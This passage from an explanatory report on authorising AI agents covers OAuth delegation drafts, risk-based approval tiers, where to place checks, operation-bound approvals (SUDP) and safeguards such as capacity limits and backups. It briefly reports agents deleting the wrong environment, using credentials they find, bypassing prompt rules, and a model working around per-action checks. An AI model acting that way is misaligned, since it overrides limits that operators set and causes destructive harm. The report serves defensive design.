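| Restricted data reaches a colleague | Possible if colleagues share the agent | Possible | Prevented if the service checks the colleague's permissions |
| Log leaves out a party | Leaves out the agent | Leaves out the person | Names both |

None of the designs stops an agent from using a credential it finds. Even an agent with a correctly written staging grant could take a token like Crane's from a file and use it, and the target system would receive only that token. The company has to keep such credentials out of the agent's reach or make them unusable without a key.

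### What the standards cover

South concludes that existing OAuth standards work well when an agent acts inside one company while its user is present. They may fall short when the agent works across companies, runs for a long time on its own or serves several people with different permissions.

In May 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which maintains OAuth, circulated a draft charter for its OAuth group that included new mechanisms for agents working on behalf of users. The charter set no date for this work, but it did for other documents, including one on Transaction Tokens, due by December 2026. According to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, these tokens carry the identities of the user and the program through a chain of calls, but only within one trusted domain, such as a single company.

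Most other proposals are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire unless someone renews them. According to the minutes of a meeting on 1 June (IETF, 2026), a participant, George Fletcher, counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months. He called the number overwhelming and had used Claude to find and evaluate the drafts.

Several early proposals have expired. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) sets out a way for users to authorise agents to act on their behalf. South's paper cites it as an example of true delegation, but the draft expired in February 2026. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), which proposed another extension to let agents obtain tokens for their users, expired in April. An expired draft may still be a good idea, but a company that builds on one can't expect other companies' products to support it.

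Newer drafts are mostly attempts to combine existing mechanisms. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman et al., 2026), revised in July, describes how to use established standards instead of defining new protocols. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines user consent, tokens tied to a particular service and key, and token exchange to narrow permissions, without adding new token fields. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines OAuth extensions for agents that pass authority along a chain.

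According to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), further agreement is necessary because no specification defines a consistent way to use the existing "act" field across different kinds of token. The retailer can set its own rules for "act" within its own systems, but an outside supplier might interpret the field differently or ignore it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, had no authentication in its first version. By October 2025 it had adopted OAuth 2.1, an update to OAuth with stricter security rules. South notes that the protocol's rules cover the connection between the agent's software and the MCP server, but not how that server then logs in to a service such as GitHub. The server might receive a token that identifies both the engineer and the agent, then call GitHub with a shared key that identifies neither. Zhou and Zhang's later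 survey still describes MCP's scopes as coarse compared with research systems that tie authority to individual operations.

### Where limited grants fall short

Many older systems can't read a token with two identities. A broker can log in for the agent, but the old system's log will then show only the broker's account, so the broker has to keep a fuller record. The company also has to block direct access to the old system, or an agent with the password could bypass the broker.

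A service's permissions may also be too coarse for the task. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The company records this limit correctly, but the mail service offers only a general permission to send mail, so the agent's valid credential would let it send any document to anyone. The limit holds only if the credential and its checks allow nothing beyond what the user approved. Here they allow far more, so something else must check the recipient and the content before the message reaches the mail service.

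It is also hard to write a grant before anyone knows how the agent will do the task. Zhou and Zhang propose choosing the plan and the permissions together. Suppose the retailer's agent can repair staging in two ways. It can read the logs in "orders-b" and rebuild the environment, or it can copy the settings from "orders-a" and rebuild. The second plan needs access to production, so an administrator who looks only at that plan would grant that access. If both plans work well enough, the agent should choose the one that fits within the three permissions it already has.

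This only helps if the agent can find a suitable plan, which may require some access. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving the agent limited authority to explore first. The retailer could start by granting permission to read "orders-b", then add permission to rebuild once the agent has found the fault. More stages would interrupt engineers with more approval requests, which they are likely to grant without much thought when tired.

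Some systems use a language model to choose the permissions from a description of the task. South describes a version in which the user approves an instruction such as "book travel for a conference", and software translates it into specific permissions. The translation can be wrong, and narrowing the grant later won't necessarily correct it. If the model reads the retailer's old planning page, it may identify "orders-a" as the test environment and request permission to rebuild it. The engineer could make the same mistake herself. If the agent's ceiling also allowed rebuilds in production, the server would issue a valid, short-lived token, naming both the engineer and the agent, that let the agent destroy the wrong environment.

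Even a correct grant can lead to harm. Suppose a colleague has spent a week preparing test data in "orders-b" and hasn't saved a copy elsewhere. The repair agent rebuilds the environment, as the engineer asked, which deletes the data. None of these controls would have stopped it, because the token was valid, the target was right and the agent stayed within its scope.

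## Which actions need approval, and where should the check be made?

The colleague's test data might have survived if the repair agent had needed approval before rebuilding "orders-b". But if an agent asks before every command, its user soon starts approving requests without reading them. A company has to choose which actions are worth interrupting the user for, then put the check where the agent can't bypass it.

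### Sorting actions by risk

In most cases, an action's reversibility, reach and uncertainty determine whether it needs approval. Reversibility is whether the company can restore the earlier state, and how quickly. Reach is how many systems and people the action can affect. Uncertainty is how much is still unknown about the target or the effect when the agent acts.

Official guidance uses similar criteria. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and other cyber agencies, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), by the Singapore government agency IMDA, also considers whether the agent can change data or only read it. It warns that a change is harder to reverse once it has created an obligation to someone else, such as a contract.

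Here is how six actions from the retailer's on-call work might compare:

| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Uncertainty | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a staging log | Nothing changes, but nobody can recall a secret the agent has read | One environment, and wherever the text goes next | Low | No approval |
| Restart staging | Back within minutes | Developers who are using it | Low once the agent has confirmed the name | No approval |
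| Change a setting | Easy if the agent saved the old value | One service or many | Varies with the setting | No approval for a fixed list of staging settings; a colleague approves others |
| Rotate a key | The old key may be gone for good | Every program that uses the key | High, because there may be no full list of those programs | A colleague approves, and both keys work for a while |
| Delete a volume | Impossible without a separate copy | Everyone who needs the data | High if the name comes from an old document | A colleague approves, and deletion is delayed |
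| Grant access | The grant is easy to withdraw, but its consequences may not be | Everything the permission opens | High | A person does it |

Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and disabling the old one. Any program that still has the old key will stop working, but an agent might treat rotation as harmless because it is routine security work. Somebody can withdraw access after an agent grants it, but by then the holder may have copied customer records. If the agent grants access to itself, it also changes what it can do in every other row. The Australian guidance recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

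How an action is handled should depend on the worst of its three properties, not their average. A volume that only two people use has little reach, but if it holds the only copy of their work, the agent shouldn't delete it without approval.

Uncertainty is harder to classify in advance because it depends on the situation. The retailer can decide today that deletions need approval, but it doesn't know that "orders-test" will be missing. The Australian guidance advises that designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary, and that agents should stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. The retailer can do both by listing conditions that software can test. For example, if the target named in a runbook doesn't exist, the agent loses its permission to change anything until somebody replies. It would then stop at its first error instead of searching the wiki for another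 candidate.

IMDA describes how Dayos, which sells automation software, sorted its own IT tickets by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

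This is the company's own account, which includes the money saved but no error rate. Mistakes in the first group can do lasting damage, even though Dayos considers every action in it reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset won't undo what the impostor has read. The first group also includes access requests, while changes to permissions are in the group the agent can't touch. Fulfilling an access request usually means changing somebody's permissions, so Dayos must be drawing a finer distinction than its labels show.

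### Four places for a check

The retailer could put a check in the prompt, the agent's software or the deployment pipeline, or at the resource, meaning the service that controls the environment or holds the data.

| Place | What it knows about the task | What can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's request in her own words | Any action, if the model forgets or misapplies the rule |
| Agent's software | The request and the proposed command | Effects hidden inside a script, and programs running outside the tool |
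| Deployment pipeline | The proposed change, its author and its test results | Direct commands to a live system |
| Resource | The caller, the operation and the exact target | Actions through another interface that has no check |

IMDA prefers approvals that the system enforces, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. A prompt rule can also fail when the agent obeys it. If the engineer writes "ask me before deleting anything in production" and the agent has concluded from the old planning page that "orders-a" is the test environment, the agent has no reason to ask.

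The agent's software can compare the command with the engineer's request even if the agent doesn't raise the question, but it needs a description of what the command does. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and the changes it may make. The software could check this list against what the user has approved. If the list omits an effect, the check misses it, so somebody must update the contract whenever the tool changes.

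A pipeline suits changes to code because reviewers can inspect a change before it affects anything. It works best if the agent has no other way to make changes. GitHub says the cloud agent in Copilot, its AI coding product, can push code to only one branch and can't run git commands directly. A similar limit on the retailer's agent would still allow the direct deletion.

A check at the resource covers every request that arrives through the interface it guards, whether from a script, an agent or a person. It is also made against the actual target. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies the object a request refers to before authorising it, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object. This would catch cases where a name has come to refer to a different object since the approval.

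However, the resource usually has the least information about an action's purpose. The engineer asked only for a repair to staging, but the service that controls "orders-a" can't enforce that limit unless it receives it, for instance in a scoped token or a signed approval that it can verify.

So for deletions, the retailer needs its strictest check at the resource, and can use the earlier checks to stop mistakes sooner and explain them better. Reading a log needs only a permission check. For a setting stored as code, a check in the pipeline is enough if the agent can't change the live value directly.

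An agent may be able to get around any of these checks if they consider only one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported in July 2026 that a long-running model had worked around checks on single actions. OpenAI responded partly by adding a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it.

### Approving one exact operation

When the engineer approves a repair, the agent still chooses the commands. An operation-bound approval instead covers a particular action on a particular target. Similarly, when a bank customer confirms a payment, her approval is valid only for the payee and amount on her screen.

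SUDP, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, applies this idea to agents that need to use a secret. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe three parties. The agent requests an operation, an authoriser approves it, and a custodian holds the secret and carries out the operation. The description of an operation, *o*, contains:

- the type of action, its target and any detailed limits;
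- who may use the approval, and who may receive a secret if the operation releases one;
- when the approval expires and how many times the custodian may carry out the operation.

In the retailer's case, *o* might allow one use of the key that controls the environments, to rebuild "orders-b" before 3:20. The approval would work like this:

1. The agent sends *o* to the custodian.
2. The custodian adds a random number, *r*, which works once and expires within minutes, and sends both to the authoriser's device.
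3. The device shows her the operation. If she agrees, a security key or similar device signs a value calculated from *o* and *r*. The same step produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the secret.
4. The custodian marks *r* as used, checks the expiry time and recalculates the value from the operation it received.
5. If the signature matches, the custodian carries out the operation. The agent gets the result but never the secret.

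The signed value is

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The symbol ‖ joins pieces of data, and the label records what the signature is for. If the agent changes "orders-b" to "orders-a" after the approval, H(o) changes, so β changes and the signature no longer matches. The agent can't try again with the same random number, because the custodian invalidates it even when the check fails.

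The cryptography protects only what *o* contains. If *o* refers to "the stored configuration" and somebody edits it after the approval, the custodian would rebuild "orders-b" from a file the authoriser never saw. Yu and colleagues therefore require *o* to include a fingerprint of each piece of outside content that affects the action. They also require the authoriser's device to show the whole operation, because otherwise she could sign something she hasn't read.

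The environment can also change after the approval. A colleague might upload test data to "orders-b" two minutes later, and the signature would still be valid. To catch this, the retailer could include a condition in *o* that nobody has written to the environment since a certain time. The service would have to test that condition just before the rebuild, as Shajari proposed for queued orders.

Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP has six of the seven security properties they define, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, keeping the secret safe from someone who can read the custodian's memory while it is running, requires special hardware. Their software adds less than a millisecond to each call, but a person still has to read the request and can mistake a production system for a staging one.

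Asking for a signature on every operation would bring back approval fatigue. SUDP lets an authoriser sign a list of operations at once, or give a standing approval for low-risk repeated actions such as reading an inbox. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval when several tool calls carry out the same decision. For the retailer, one signature could cover a restart, a rebuild and a test of "orders-b", provided the screen lists all three. A standing approval to delete volumes would defeat the purpose of the approval step, because the agent could then delete a volume without a person reviewing that deletion first.

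### Keeping two people in the two-person rule

An exact approval doesn't guarantee that a second person was involved, because the engineer who started the agent could sign it herself. To keep the two-person rule, the retailer has to treat her as the author of whatever the agent proposes and require someone else's approval.

GitHub applies this rule to pull requests, which are proposed code changes that reviewers examine before they are merged into the main code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a user asks Copilot for a pull request, that user's approval doesn't count towards the number the repository requires, so another reviewer must approve it. GitHub also doesn't let the agent approve or merge its own work. If an automation starts the agent on a schedule, GitHub attributes the work to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve it.

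The other reviewer may no longer have to be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators can let an approval from Copilot's review tool count towards the number required. The option is in preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits void Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

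A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests that Copilot's own cloud agent opens. The September announcement of the new approvals makes no exception for these pull requests. GitHub's documentation still says that a human must review and merge them, but that human might be the user who requested the work. If a repository requires one approval and accepts Copilot's, an administrator should test whether the requester can merge the change without a colleague seeing it.

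Two AI tools can catch each other's mistakes. The Australian guidance suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well when the stakes are high. But two tools from the same company may misread a change in the same way, and neither would have heard in the office that a colleague is using staging this week. If a company adopted the two-person rule so that two people would review each change, it should not count Copilot's approvals toward the required number, or should count them only for files such as documentation.

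The same rule should apply to operations work outside the repository. The agent's session should record who started it, and the service that accepts approvals should refuse one from that person or from anyone who edited the agent's plan. If nobody else is awake, the engineer may still need emergency access to production, but her agent doesn't need the same exception because she can use that access herself and leave a record.

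### Safeguards that need no approver

On 28 February 2017, an AWS engineer was investigating a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service. The engineer was authorised to do the work and was following an established playbook. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer ran a command meant to remove a small number of servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more.

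Those servers supported two other parts of S3, including the index that records where each stored object is. Both needed a full restart, which AWS hadn't done in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than the company expected. The mistake happened at 9:37 a.m., and S3 wasn't working normally again until 1:54 p.m. Other AWS services that relied on it also failed.

A second person might have spotted the wrong input, or might have approved the command because it was familiar and came from a trusted playbook. AWS's account of its remedies concentrates on the tool, which it changed to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would leave a part of the system below its minimum capacity. AWS also checked its other tools for similar limits and brought forward work to divide the index into smaller sections, so that a failure would affect less of it.

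The limit on capacity applies regardless of who enters the command or why. The retailer could similarly use a service that blocks deletion of the only environment receiving customer orders. This would protect "orders-a" even if the engineer, the agent and the runbook all had the name wrong.

A limit on speed would help less there, because it gives someone time to notice only when an action consists of many small steps. Deleting production takes one request, which even a limit of one deletion per day would allow. For that action, the retailer needs delayed deletion, which Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS incident.

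Separating environments, the remedy Replit chose for its databases, would also help. If the retailer kept staging and production in different cloud accounts, an agent with only a staging login would get an error when it confused the two names, unless it had found a production key.

In a dry run, a tool reports what a command would do without doing it. For the retailer, the report could list the databases in "orders-a" and the time of the latest order. An order placed two minutes ago would be a strong sign that "orders-a" isn't staging. The agent can read the report itself, or the software can check it against a rule and block the command if it fails. But the system can change between the dry run and the real command, and not every tool offers dry runs.

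Independent backups, like the ones that saved PocketOS's data, are more dependable if engineers practise restoring them. Practice can also show how long a recovery will take, which AWS discovered during the outage when it had to restart S3. AWS also couldn't update its public status page for the first two hours because the tool for editing it depended on S3. A company can make a similar mistake by keeping its recovery instructions on the system it needs to recover.

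These safeguards can also change which actions need approval. If the retailer's service automatically copies "orders-b" before each rebuild and keeps the copy for a week, the company can reverse the rebuild. The agent could then repair staging without waking anyone, and the colleague would get her test data back.

### What the checks cost

Each approval makes somebody wait. If a colleague takes ten minutes to answer at night, requiring approval for all six actions in the table would add an hour to a repair that used each of them once. Requiring it only for the key and the volume would add 20 minutes. Expiry can lengthen the wait. SUDP's random number lasts only minutes, so if a colleague needs half an hour to wake up and reach a computer, the agent may have to ask again.

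Checks also block harmless work. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new safeguards conservative, then kept adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A strict rule can also do harm during an outage. For example, a minimum-capacity limit might prevent an engineer from removing servers that are spreading a fault, so someone needs a way to override it.

Approval requirements create pressure for exceptions. By default, GitHub doesn't run its automated workflows, such as tests, on Copilot's code until a person approves. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (March 2026) acknowledged that this slows down feedback on the agent's work and introduced a setting that lets administrators skip the approval. GitHub warns that without approval, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository. Skipping it may be reasonable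 for a team whose workflows have no secrets and can't change anything, but it removes an important check when workflows can deploy to production.

An exception to an approval rule is safer when it specifies the action and the target, has an end date and leaves a record. An exception such as "The agent may restart staging without approval until Friday" is easy to review when it expires. Turning off all approval prompts because one was annoying also removes the check on deletions, and people may forget to turn the prompts back on.

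The retailer could watch for signs that a check has become a formality. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. If colleagues approve every key rotation within two seconds, they probably aren't checking which programs use the key. The retailer could then keep both the old and new keys valid for a day, which would do more good than asking for another approval.
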